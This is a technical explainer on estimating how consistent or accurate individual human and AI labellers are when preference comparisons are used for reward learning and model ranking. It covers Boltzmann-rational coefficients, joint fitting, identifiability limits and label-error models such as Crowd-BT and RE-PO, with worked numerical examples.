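One more comparison solves the problem. Suppose the noisy labeller also compares A with C and picks A 57% of the time, a log-odds of 0.3. The careful labeller is then 3/0.3 = 10 times as consistent as the noisy one. B is 0.6/0.3 = 2 times as far above C as A is, so B correctly ranks above A.

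Two labellers can be compared even if they answer different questions, as long as both sets of answers determine the same difference in utility. Suppose Tom never compares A with C but picks A over B 57% of the time and B over C 53% of the time. His log-odds are 0.28 and 0.12, and their sum, 0.40, is his implied log-odds for A over C, because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps. Dividing Maya's 1.386 by this sum gives 3.4 again.

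Other labellers can also provide the link. Suppose Tom and Lin both judge a different pair, and Tom is twice as consistent as Lin. Maya is then 3.4 × 2 = 6.8 times as consistent as Lin, even if she and Lin have never judged any of the same options. Each link adds sampling error, so long chains give poor estimates. Xu and colleagues tried their method on sparse data in which all the options were still linked, but leave a systematic theory of limited overlap to future work.

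This requirement rules out some common ways of collecting data. In the data collected by Bai and colleagues, each crowdworker compared replies in their own conversations. If every reply has its own utility, two of those workers normally never judge the same difference in utility, so their relative coefficients are undetermined however many comparisons they make. A developer can avoid this by giving all labellers a small set of common pairs, which, unlike calibration questions, need no answer key.

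### When a ratio is enough

Ranking the options requires only ratios, since multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant doesn't change their order. Deciding how much weight to give each labeller's answers also requires only ratios. The information one answer carries about a utility gap is proportional to β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the better option. For A and C, one answer from Maya carries about as much information as eight from Tom, and this ratio is the same in every row of the table above.

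The comparisons also let us predict how often a labeller will make mistakes. If A is better than C, Maya will get that pair wrong 20% of the time, whatever scale we choose. But if the error rate is high for the whole pool, the developer can't tell whether hiring better labellers would reduce it, because the options may be close in quality. A high relative coefficient doesn't show that a labeller is right, either. Xu and colleagues warn that their coefficient measures how strongly a judge follows the ranking the model infers, not objective correctness.

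The scale also matters when utilities are weighed against something else. Freedman and colleagues' system decides whether asking a labeller a question is worth the cost, which it measures in the same units as utility. Doubling all the utilities and halving all the coefficients would fit the comparisons equally well, but it would halve the cost of each question relative to the utilities. The system would then ask more questions only because the units had changed.

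Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the utilities, which matters if a developer wants to combine comparisons with other feedback. Maya's preference for A over C is compatible with both replies being excellent and with both being useless. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) combines comparisons with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and notes that ratings carry information about the average utility of the options, while comparisons do not. The average is irrelevant to the paper's task of picking the best few, because shifting all the utilities by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. It matters when deciding whether any of the options is good enough to use.

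Fixing the range of the utilities gives every labeller a reliability estimate that looks absolute but depends on the range chosen. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, study one person choosing between lotteries. They set the utility of winning nothing to 0 and the utility of the largest relevant prize to 1, then estimate the utility curve together with the size of the person's random error. The inverse of that error size corresponds to β.

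Suppose this person values money in proportion to its amount, and picks the better lottery 73% of the time when the expected prizes differ by $20. The log-odds are then 1. If the analyst sets the largest relevant prize at $100, the $20 difference is a utility gap of 0.2 and β is 5. If the analyst sets it at $200, the gap is 0.1 and β is 10, although the person's answers are the same. Fixing the range adds information only if someone has measured it independently.

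### Why a general impossibility result does not apply

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a result that seems to contradict all this. It describes a person by a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner may ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour regardless. So even an observer who can predict everything a person will do can't work out from behaviour alone what the person wants.

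Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such contrived planners. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A short program can derive a person's behaviour from any correct explanation of it. Another short program can turn that behaviour into an absurd explanation, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by rote, or wants to do precisely what they do and always succeeds. The absurd explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest correct one. A sensible account of the person's biases probably needs a longer program than the absurd explanations do, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments for this.

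They also show that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward gives an explanation that fits equally well and is about equally simple. The contrarian reading of Maya and Tom is a special case of this reversal.

They regard the ambiguity in a reward's shift and scale as harmless, since neither affects which outcomes a person prefers. The ambiguity about irrationality is more serious, because someone who picks the wrong explanation of a person's behaviour may work against that person's real wishes. Observing the person in more situations does not necessarily resolve this ambiguity.

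The theorem of Xu and colleagues is compatible with this result because the Boltzmann-rational model permits only a very narrow class of planners, in which each labeller has a single β for every question. Maya's log-odds are 1.386 for A over C, 0.405 for B over C and 0.981 for A over B. If her β could vary freely from question to question, any utilities in the order A, B, C would fit. For example, with A at 100, B at 99 and C at 0, β values of about 0.014, 0.004 and 0.98 reproduce these log-odds. If β could also be negative, any three different utilities would fit, in any order. This is essentially Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem on a small scale.

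A constant β therefore determines the relative sizes of the gaps, and a positive β determines the order. Determining the ratio between Maya's β and Tom's also requires assuming that they share the same utilities. None of these assumptions comes from the choices themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they define in advance what counts as approximately rational behaviour, and they argue that people rely on similar assumptions whenever they judge one another's motives.

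They also think noisy rationality is too strong an assumption, because people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. If Maya tends to pick the longer reply even when it is no better, the fitted utility will include length. The identifiability theorem shows that only one set of numbers fits her choices once the scale and sign are fixed, but those numbers may still misrepresent what she values.

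### The same problem in models of consumer choice

Researchers who study consumers and travellers have long dealt with the same ambiguity. Their models usually give each option a few attributes, such as price and travel time, and estimate how much weight people put on each. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, Swait and Louviere (1993) pointed out that the unit of utility in these models is inversely related to the variance of the random error, a basic property that many users overlooked. The β of reward learning is called the scale parameter in this literature.

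Suppose a survey finds weights of 2 for price and 1 for time in one city, and weights of 1 and 0.5 in another. The second city's residents may care half as much about both attributes, or they may care just as much but answer more erratically. The choices show only that price matters twice as much as time in both cities.

Researchers later disputed whether choices can separate noise from tastes when both vary from person to person. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) examines the claim that much of the variation between consumers is in scale, a single factor that multiplies all of a person's weights. Consumers who differ only in scale correspond to labellers who share utilities and differ only in β. The paper develops a model that lets both scale and tastes vary, and compares it with simpler models on ten data sets.

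Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that these models can't separate differences in scale from differences in individual coefficients. If people differ only in scale, their weights for price and time are perfectly correlated. But the weights may also be correlated because people who care more about price happen to care more about time. A model with a separate term for random scale may fit the data better, but Hess and Rose attribute the improvement to its more flexible description of how the weights vary. Their objection doesn't apply to studies that tie scale to something measurable about the person or the choice situation.

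Jointly estimating β and utilities avoids this problem by assuming that labellers do not differ in taste. A developer can test consequences of this assumption when two labellers share several pairs. Tom's log-odds should be Maya's divided by 3.4 on every shared pair. Maya picks B over C 60% of the time, so Tom should pick B about 53% of the time. If he picks it 75% of the time, and chance can't explain the difference, no single ratio relates their log-odds. Tom may want something different from Maya, or he may know more about B. Even perfectly proportional log-odds would not show that Tom is noisier than Maya, because they would be the same if he were no noisier but cared 3.4 times less about every difference.

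## Fitting utilities and coefficients together

Dividing one log-odds by another, as we did for Maya and Tom, works when two labellers have answered many questions about the same pair. Most projects collect only a few answers on each of many pairs, so the ratio varies from pair to pair. A joint fit instead estimates all the utilities and coefficients at once, choosing the values that make the full set of comparisons most probable.

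### The joint likelihood and its gradients

Xu and colleagues group the answers by labeller and pair, which keeps the formula short. Let n be the number of times labeller k compared i with j, and y the share of those answers that favoured i. Let p be the share that the model predicts, 1/(1 + exp(−β_k(U(i) − U(j)))). The joint log-likelihood is then

ℓ = sum over all labellers and pairs of n·[ y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p) ]

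A tie counts as half an answer for each option. To climb towards the maximum, the algorithm needs the gradients, which show how fast ℓ rises as each number increases:

for U(i): the sum, over labellers k and options j, of n·β_k·(y − p)

for β_k: the sum, over the pairs that k judged, of n·(U(i) − U(j))·(y − p)

Both gradients contain y − p, the difference between the labeller's choice and the model's predicted probability. In the first gradient, this difference is multiplied by the labeller's coefficient, β. Suppose the current estimate puts A one unit above C, and a labeller picks C. If her β is 2, the model gave A an 88% chance, so her answer pushes A's utility down with a gradient of size 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. If her β is 0.5, the model gave A a 62% chance, and the gradient's size is 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31. The same answer therefore counts almost six times as much from the more consistent labeller,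 and this weight comes from the fitted β rather than being set by hand.

In the second gradient, the utility gap takes the place of the coefficient. If a labeller with β = 1 picks the worse of two options that are 2 units apart, the downward pull on β is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. If the options are only 0.2 apart, the pull is 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11. A mistake on an easy question therefore lowers a labeller's β far more than a mistake on a close call. A "mistake" here means a disagreement with the fitted utilities, since the algorithm has no other standard.

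### Alternating between utilities and coefficients

The simplest algorithm fits one set of numbers at a time:

1. Set every coefficient to 1 and fit the utilities. This is the pooled fit.
2. Hold the utilities fixed and fit each labeller's coefficient. This is the calibration calculation from before, with estimated utilities in place of known ones.
3. Divide the coefficients by a common factor so that they multiply to 1, and multiply the utilities by the same factor.
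4. Fit the utilities again with the new coefficients, and repeat from step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

Each fit can only raise the likelihood, and the rescaling leaves it unchanged.

Suppose two labellers, Nina and Omar, each compare three options 100 times per pair.

| Choice | Nina | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88 | 62 |
| B over C | 88 | 62 |
| A over C | 98 | 73 |

Nina and Omar together pick A over B, or B over C, in 300 of 400 comparisons, and A over C in 171 of 200. With the utilities centred on 0, the pooled fit puts A at 0.98, B at 0 and C at −0.98. It predicts that both labellers will pick A over B 73% of the time, which is too low for Nina and too high for Omar. Step 2 corrects this by giving Nina a coefficient of 2.01 and Omar one of 0.50. After rescaling, the coefficients are 2.00 and 0.50 and the utilities are 0.99, 0 and −0.99, and another round doesn't change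 them.

These answers are the averages, rounded to whole numbers, that labellers with coefficients of 2 and 0.5 would give if the utilities were 1, 0 and −1, so the fit has recovered the right values almost exactly. Real answers would scatter around these averages, and even with 300 answers from each labeller, the 95% interval for the ratio of the coefficients runs from about 2.7 to 6.0.

One round is enough here because both labellers judged every pair equally often and B lies halfway between A and C. The pooled fit already has the right spacing, so the joint fit adds the coefficients but hardly changes the utilities.

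The utilities change much more when labellers label different pairs. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, B's true utility was twice as far above C's as A's was, but a careful labeller (β = 3) compared only A with C and a noisy one (β = 0.3) compared only B with C. Suppose the noisy labeller also compares A with C, all three sets of answers are the same size, and the answers match the model's probabilities exactly. The table shows how the algorithm progresses when it starts from equal coefficients.

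| Round | B's height above C, divided by A's | Careful β divided by noisy β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 8.3 |
| Final | 2 | 10 |

The first round repeats the pooled fit's error of ranking A above B. But the coefficients fitted to those wrong utilities are good enough to put B ahead in the second round. Progress then slows, and the ratio of the coefficients takes roughly ten more rounds to come within 1% of 10.

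Researchers rarely finish one fit before starting the other. In *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) take one small gradient step for the utilities and one for the coefficients in every round. Their random-utility model divides the size of the random error by the labeller's coefficient. Gumbel-distributed errors give the Boltzmann-rational model, and normally distributed errors give a version of Thurstone's 1927 model. The model also covers labellers who rank more than two options at once.

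Xu and colleagues also update the utilities and coefficients together, but they write each coefficient as β = exp(α) and search over α. This keeps β positive, and if the coefficients multiply to 1, the α's sum to 0. The gradient for α is the gradient for β multiplied by β. They use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, because some combinations of judge and pair have far more answers than others. Each step takes time proportional to the number of comparisons, or less if the program first groups repeated ones.

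### Starting values and local optima

With the coefficients fixed, the negative log-likelihood is convex (bowl-shaped) in the utilities, so an algorithm that always moves downhill can't get stuck above the lowest point. It is also convex in the coefficients when the utilities are fixed. Jin and colleagues prove both statements for a broad family of error distributions that includes the Gumbel and the normal.

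Fitting the utilities and the β coefficients together is not a convex problem, because the probabilities depend on β multiplied by the utility gap. Suppose a labeller picks A over C 73% of the time. A β of 2 with a gap of 0.5 fits this perfectly, and so does a β of 0.5 with a gap of 2. Halfway between these solutions, β and the gap are both 1.25 and the predicted share is 83%, which fits worse. In a convex problem, the point halfway between two equally good solutions would fit at least as well as they do.

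Fixing the scale rules out one of those two solutions, but the algorithm can still settle on a poor one. Suppose one labeller picks A over C 95 times out of 100, and five others each pick C over A 60 times out of 100. If coefficients must be zero or above, either A is better and the five others are guessing, with a log-likelihood of −366, or C is better and the first labeller is guessing, with a log-likelihood of −406. The first explanation fits far better, but the pooled answers favour C by 305 to 295, so an algorithm that starts from equal coefficients puts C slightly ahead. It then gives the first labeller a coefficient of zero, so that labeller's answers stop affecting the utilities. To reach the better solution, it would have to pass through a tie between A and C, where the log-likelihood falls to −416.

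A developer can guard against this by starting the algorithm from several sets of coefficients and keeping the result with the highest likelihood. A higher likelihood still doesn't prove that A is better, because the five labellers may have a good reason for their mild preference.

Jin and colleagues allow negative coefficients, which removes the trap in this example. Both rankings then fit equally well, because either the five labellers or the one can be treated as adversarial, and which ranking the fit reaches depends on the starting point. Jin and colleagues start every coefficient at 1 and acknowledge that this assumes most labellers are trustworthy.

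Jin and colleagues' own simulations suggest that the assumption can fail when data are scarce. In one, nine labellers judged 20 options and gave about 76 answers each. Three had coefficients of 5 and six had coefficients of 0.25. The fitted ranking was scored by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The average over 100 runs was 0.805, with a spread of ±0.051. When a third of the labellers were adversarial, the average fell to 0.709 and the spread widened to ±0.380. These figures are almost exactly what we would see if about six of the 100 runs produced an upside-down ranking and the rest scored as before.

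If every coefficient starts at 0 and all the utilities start equal, both gradients are zero and the algorithm never leaves its starting point. If the coefficients start at 1 instead, only their gradient is zero. The first step then moves the utilities towards the pooled fit, after which the coefficients start to change too.

Jin and colleagues prove that, from a good starting point, each round of their algorithm shrinks the distance from the true values by a constant factor, until only the error due to limited data remains. For the Bradley–Terry version, the starting point must be within half the smallest coefficient of the true values. Some of their simulations mix coefficients of 10 and 0.25, and no set of equal coefficients is that close to both, however the coefficients are scaled. The algorithm still worked well in those simulations, but this doesn't follow from the proof. Jin and colleagues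 leave finding provably good starting values to future work.

### Perfectly consistent labellers

If a labeller never contradicts the fitted ranking, the joint fit has no finite solution. If Nina had picked the higher-ranked option all 300 times, the likelihood of her choices would keep rising as her coefficient grew, as it does for a labeller who answers every calibration question correctly.

In a joint fit, Nina's growing coefficient also distorts the other estimates. The coefficients must multiply to 1, so Omar's shrinks as hers grows. To fit his answers, his β times the gap between A and B must still be about 0.49, so the utilities grow. The program stops only when it reaches its step limit, and the estimates it prints depend on that limit, although they still rank the options correctly.

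The data do set a lower limit on Nina's consistency. If her β times the gap between A and B were 4.2, she would have had about a 5% chance of a perfect record, so the true value is probably higher. She is therefore probably at least eight times as consistent as Omar, but we can't tell from the answers how much more.

A perfect record may also be luck. A labeller who gives only five answers, each by tossing a coin, has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the ranking every time and so getting an infinite coefficient. A prior that favours moderate coefficients keeps such estimates finite.

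Coefficients near zero also cause problems. Xu and colleagues dropped one AI judge because its coefficient was approximately zero, which made the computation unstable. Their normalisation probably contributed, since zero has no finite logarithm and one coefficient close to zero forces the others to become very large.

### How much the joint fit gains in theory and simulation

*Relatively Rational*, which Taku Yamagata and colleagues presented at a 2024 workshop on human feedback, applies joint fitting to reward learning under the Boltzmann-rational model. The paper analyses how assuming that all labellers are equally rational affects the accuracy of the utilities. Its experiments use an action-advice setting, in which an agent works out how to behave by treating the learned utilities as rewards, and it reports that the joint method performs better. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from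 Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* presents a related method, which extends Advise, a Bayesian algorithm for learning from human feedback, to several trainers and estimates each trainer's reliability.

Jin and colleagues measured the gain over the pooled fit in simulations with 20 options and nine labellers, three in one group and six in the other. The table gives the average τ over 100 runs.

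| Coefficients (three / six labellers) | Answers per labeller | Pooled fit | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0.25 | 304 | 0.879 | 0.964 |
| 10 / 0.25 | 76 | 0.712 | 0.882 |
| 2.5 / 1 | 304 | 0.863 | 0.875 |
| 2.5 / 1 | 76 | 0.708 | 0.702 |
| 2.5 / 2.5 | 304 | 0.933 | 0.931 |
| 2.5 / 2.5 | 76 | 0.820 | 0.807 |

When some labellers were 40 times as consistent as others, the joint fit cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 6% to 2% with 304 answers per labeller. When the ratio was only 2.5, the joint fit helped slightly with 304 answers per labeller and not at all with 76. When all the labellers were equally consistent, it did slightly worse than pooling, because it had to estimate nine coefficients that did not differ.

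A recent theoretical comparison favours the joint fit more clearly. In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) use such a fit to combine people's judgements into one ranking, then correct a predictive model's scores with that ranking. They claim the first proof that the joint fit is strictly more efficient than the pooled one when labellers differ, meaning that its estimates of the utilities vary less. Their formula for the joint fit's precision subtracts the information used to estimate the coefficients. The result assumes that the labellers share utilities, and it holds as the number of comparisons grows without limit. It is therefore compatible with Jin and colleagues' results for 76 answers, where estimating the coefficients can still do more harm than good.

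Xu and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood estimates of the utilities and coefficients approach the true values as comparisons accumulate, and that their errors become normally distributed, which justifies confidence intervals. The proof assumes that every judge can receive every pair and that the true values lie within known bounds, which excludes infinite coefficients. It applies only to the highest-likelihood solution within those bounds, which an algorithm may not find if it gets stuck at a local optimum.

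In simulations by Xu and colleagues, with 10 to 100 options and 5 to 20 judges, the mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of comparisons, so the typical error halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. Only the joint fit's 95% intervals kept their coverage as data accumulated, and they were also narrower than the pooled fit's. The data were generated from Xu and colleagues' own model, so the simulations show that the method works when its assumptions hold.

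### Results with AI judges

In Xu and colleagues' experiments on real benchmarks, the judges are language models that compare other language models' answers. A developer can have such a judge compare every pair at little cost, whereas human labellers often answer only a few dozen questions each.

On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, the joint fit, which models each judge separately, and the pooled fit both ranked five models in the published order. The joint fit did better on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot replies. Xu and colleagues had ten AI judges compare the replies of 20 models, and checked the resulting rankings against one from the human votes. The rank correlation was 0.9955 for the joint fit and 0.9699 for the pooled one. With 20 models, swapping three pairs of neighbours in the ranking would give 0.9955, while 0.9699 requires some models to move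 more than one place. The human ranking came from an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, which treats all voters as equally reliable.

Xu and colleagues also point out that the joint fit ranks GPT-4 first, whereas the pooled fit ranked it third. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, each with a 95% interval of about ±0.21, so the difference is too small to tell which should rank higher.

The joint fit's reported intervals on Chatbot Arena were narrower than the pooled fit's, with an average width of 0.264 against 0.278. This comparison is misleading because the two fits use different units. The joint fit's scores span 1.31 from the best model to the worst, and the pooled fit's span 1.93. As a share of that range, the joint fit's intervals are wider, at 20% against 14%. The wider intervals may still be an improvement, since the pooled fit's intervals were too narrow to be trusted in the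 simulations.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues built a panel from two judges they considered good and six they considered worse. They compared the resulting rankings of models with a ranking from their full dataset, and the joint fit raised the rank correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. The joint method also produced the reference ranking, which gives that method an advantage.

The two judges chosen as good received the highest coefficients, 3.51 and 2.91, although the algorithm had no information about which they were. This is encouraging, but a judge from the supposedly worse group received 2.84. Both good judges were models from the same developer, Moonshot AI. If they share biases, they will agree for reasons unrelated to quality, which could raise both coefficients. Xu and colleagues assume that judges err independently and leave shared biases to future work.

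### Results with crowdworkers

Jin and colleagues tested their method on human labellers using two datasets with known answers. In one, 199 crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each judged which country had the larger population in 16 pairs. The dataset covered 15 countries, which form 105 possible pairs. At best, the joint fit put 94 of these pairs in the right order (τ = 0.7905) and the pooled fit 92 (τ = 0.7524).

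In the other dataset, 624 workers made 12,728 comparisons, about 20 each, of the reading difficulty of 490 English texts. The best τ rose from 0.347 with pooling to 0.376 with the joint fit. This gain is also small, though the dataset has many more options.

Both comparisons use each method's best result across several strengths of regularisation, an adjustment that stops the fit from producing extreme utilities when data are sparse. To regularise the fit, Jin and colleagues add an imaginary option with a utility of 0 and an imaginary labeller who compares it with each real option twice, preferring a different one each time. Giving these imaginary answers more weight pulls the utilities closer to 0. For the joint fit, the strongest setting gave the best ranking of the texts but lowered τ for the countries from 0.79 to 0.75. Jin and colleagues could see which setting worked because they knew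 the right answers, and they note that without such answers there is no standard for choosing one.

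## Estimating the chance of a wrong label instead

A single β suits labellers who make mistakes mostly when the options are close. But people who misclick, answer without reading or misunderstand the instructions also get easy questions wrong. The label-error model describes such labellers by their accuracy, a fixed probability of giving the right label however far apart the options are. The right labels are unknown, so an algorithm has to infer both them and the accuracies from the same answers, just as the joint fit infers both utilities and coefficients.

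### Inferring the hidden labels

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, trace the approach to Dawid and Skene, who published a method for estimating observers' error rates in 1979. The method uses expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current accuracies to work out how likely each label is to be correct.
2. Set each labeller's accuracy to the average of these probabilities over all the labels that person gave, then return to step 1.

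Suppose a labeller with accuracy 0.9 says that A is better than B, and two labellers with accuracy 0.6 say that B is better. If both answers are equally likely at the start, the odds that A is better are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

so A is better with probability 0.8, although the majority chose B. It would take six labellers with accuracy 0.6 to outvote the more accurate one.

In the second step, the accurate labeller gets a credit of 0.8 for this answer, and the other two get 0.2 each. If she has given three other answers, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.55, her new accuracy is the average of the four, which is 0.8. With the other two labellers' accuracies unchanged, the probability that A is better then falls to 0.64. The steps repeat until the numbers settle.

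We can recover accuracies without an answer key because accurate labellers agree with one another more often. Two labellers with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) if they err independently. Suppose Ana agrees with Ben 74% of the time and with Cal 74% of the time, while Ben and Cal agree 68% of the time. If all three are right more often than wrong, Ana's accuracy must be 0.9 and the others' 0.8. The method needs at least three labellers, because two give only one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies.

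These estimates depend heavily on the labellers making errors independently. If a shared misconception raised the agreement between Ben and Cal to 80%, the same calculation would give each of them an accuracy of 0.89 and Ana only 0.81.

As in the joint fit, the starting values matter. If every accuracy starts at 0.5, every label has a 0.5 probability of being correct, and later rounds change nothing. Developers therefore start the accuracies above 0.5, which also steers the fit away from the contrarian reading of the data.

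### Adding utilities

Dawid and Skene's model treats each question separately, so answers about A and B, or B and C, reveal nothing about A and C. In 2013, Chen, Bennett and colleagues put label errors on top of Bradley–Terry utilities in a model called Crowd-BT, which Cao and colleagues adapt. A labeller with accuracy a picks i over j with probability

a·p + (1 − a)·(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + exp(−(U(i) − U(j))))

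Here p is the Bradley–Terry probability with β = 1, and a is the probability that the labeller reports the resulting choice without reversing it. Even a labeller with accuracy 1 sometimes picks the worse of two close options.

*Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) combines utilities with a hidden label that all the labellers share. It calculates each option's utility from its measured attributes and uses the difference in utility to set the starting odds for EM. If the current utilities put B one unit above A in the earlier example, the starting odds that A is better are 0.37 instead of 1. The three labels multiply those odds by 4, so A is better with probability 0.6.

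### Where the mistakes fall

The table shows how often three labellers pick the better option. They all succeed 80% of the time when the utility gap is 2.

| Utility gap | Fixed accuracy of 0.8 | Crowd-BT, accuracy 0.9 | Boltzmann-rational, β = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 59% |
| 1 | 80% | 68% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| 8 | 80% | 90% | 99.6% |

It is easy to identify a labeller whose accuracy doesn't depend on the gap from close comparisons, but they hardly help to distinguish Crowd-BT from the Boltzmann-rational model. With a gap of 1, telling the two apart would take roughly 5,000 answers. With a gap of 8, 50 answers would contain about five mistakes under Crowd-BT and probably none under the Boltzmann-rational model. Very easy questions are therefore the best for detecting label errors, even though they reveal little about β.

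A developer can also test the models without knowing any gaps. Suppose a labeller picks A over B 86% of the time and B over C 86% of the time. Under the Boltzmann-rational model the log-odds add up, so they should pick A over C 97% of the time. Under Crowd-BT, a labeller with accuracy 0.9 would also make each of the first two choices 86% of the time if the gaps between A and B and between B and C were both 3, but would pick A over C only 90% of the time.

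With enough data, those three percentages determine the accuracy, even for a single labeller, provided it is above 0.5. Crowd-BT has an absolute scale, which β lacks, because it assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 before any label errors. The comparisons therefore determine the accuracy only if that formula is right.

A single slip also affects the two models differently. If the utility gap is 8 and β is 1, the labeller chooses the worse option with a probability of about 1 in 3,000, so the fit will change the utilities considerably to make that choice more probable. Under Crowd-BT with an accuracy of 0.9, the same choice has a probability of 10%, and the fit can treat it as a misclick.

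Crowd-BT can also represent a labeller who reverses answers, perhaps because he misread which button means "better". A labeller with accuracy 0.1 picking B is as much evidence for A as a labeller with accuracy 0.9 picking A. A negative β can also describe reversals, but it makes them most likely on easy questions. Neither model distinguishes a labeller who reverses answers by mistake from one who wants something different.

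β should fit better when labellers read carefully and differ in how finely they can judge, while label errors should fit better when labellers differ mainly in how often they fail to pay attention. Real labellers presumably do both. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for 10% random answers combines Bradley–Terry choices with a label-error rate of 5%, the same for everyone. A developer could give each labeller both a β and an error rate, but would then need many answers from each of them on close and easy pairs alike.

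Gupta and Narayanan compared a fixed error rate for each labeller with one that varied from pair to pair. They first simulated six labellers who compared wines and randomly reversed the right answer in 5% to 30% of cases. The estimated error rates ranged from 3% to 27% and put the labellers in the right order. Both versions recovered the right answer for about 98% of pairs, compared with 96% for a majority vote.

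They then used five simple classifiers as labellers to judge which of two images of handwritten digits showed the larger number. The classifiers were right in 60% to 72% of about 370,000 comparisons. A majority vote was right in 78.0%, the version with a fixed error rate in 78.1%, and the version with a varying rate in 79.7%. The fixed rate had clearly beaten the vote when the mistakes were random, but it added almost nothing when they came from actual classifiers. The varying version grouped pairs by the difference in their attributes, so its success suggests that errors depend on the pair. It isn't evidence that they follow the Boltzmann formula.

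### Trainers of differing skill in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers used a form of the label-error model before it was used to train language models. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata and colleagues (2021) considered several trainers who watch an agent and label its individual actions right or wrong. Each trainer has a consistency level, the probability that their feedback is correct. The hidden label is whether the action was the best available.

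Suppose a trainer calls an action right eight times and wrong twice, and the algorithm currently gives the action a 70% chance of being the best. The new estimate of the trainer's consistency for that action is (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2)/10 = 0.62. The algorithm repeats this calculation for each action in each situation, then averages the results into one number per trainer, giving more weight to estimates based on more feedback.

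The experiment used a small version of Pac-Man on a 5-by-5 grid. Eight simulated trainers, with consistency levels from 0.2 to 0.9, each had a 20% chance of giving feedback on an action. The estimates of consistency converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than one that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every trainer. When each trainer worked alone, one with a consistency of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8, because the algorithm learned to reverse the bad feedback.

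The agent also received points from the game, which preference data do not include. The algorithm used what it had learned from these points to judge which actions were best, so it could detect that a trainer was reversing answers, which can't be done from feedback alone.

Part of the idea predates 2021. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) extended the same underlying algorithm, Advise, to several trainers of unknown consistency. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a rule for asking trainers about the situations where their feedback should be most informative.

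### Fitting accuracy and a language model together

Cao and colleagues apply label errors to methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their method, RE-PO, the language model itself supplies p, the probability that the chosen reply is really the better one. A label from someone with accuracy a is then correct with probability

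w = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − a))

RE-PO uses w to weight each label during training. After each batch, it moves its estimate of each labeller's accuracy a tenth of the way towards the average w of that labeller's answers in the batch.

Suppose the labeller's accuracy is 0.9 and the language model gives the chosen reply only a 2% chance of being better (p = 0.02). The label is then correct with probability w = 0.16. DPO pushes the model towards the chosen reply with a strength of 1 − p = 0.98, whereas RE-PO pushes with a strength of w − p, about 0.14. If w comes from the current model and the accuracy is above 0.5, w is always larger than p, so RE-PO weakens the effect of a label that is probably wrong without reversing it. Cao and colleagues say instead that a w near zero turns the push towards the rejected reply.

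Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated accuracies converge to the true ones if the language model's probabilities already match the true preferences. This is a very strong condition, since a model that met it could be used to check the labels directly. If the model is wrong about something, labellers who get it right look inaccurate. They acknowledge that the method could fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, and they begin with models that already follow instructions well.

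A controlled test used GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added random errors to copies of a dataset. The estimated accuracies closely followed the true ones, both for one labeller and for two of differing quality. The method assumes that errors are random, so this test can't measure how well it handles errors that are more common when two responses are similar in quality.

In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues trained two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with four methods each. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's replies with reference replies. RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate in all eight cases, by 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points. The largest gain, from 28.5% to 35.5%, was for DPO on Mistral-7B. With other starting accuracies or update speeds, the gain over DPO was smaller, between 1.6 and 4.9 points.

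These gains cannot come from telling labellers apart, because the datasets did not record who gave each label and RE-PO treated all the labels as the work of one person with a single accuracy. Better evidence comes from MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified labellers. There RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B, and the gains were similar with a different AI judge. But Cao and colleagues did not report a version with one accuracy for all 227 labellers, so it is unclear how much the individual estimates contributed.

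Most of the estimated accuracies on MultiPref were close to 1, and a minority were much lower. When Cao and colleagues raised the starting accuracy from 0.80 towards 0.99, the main group moved closer to 1, but the low-scoring minority remained. The estimates may therefore be more useful for finding unusual labellers than for measuring anyone's accuracy exactly.

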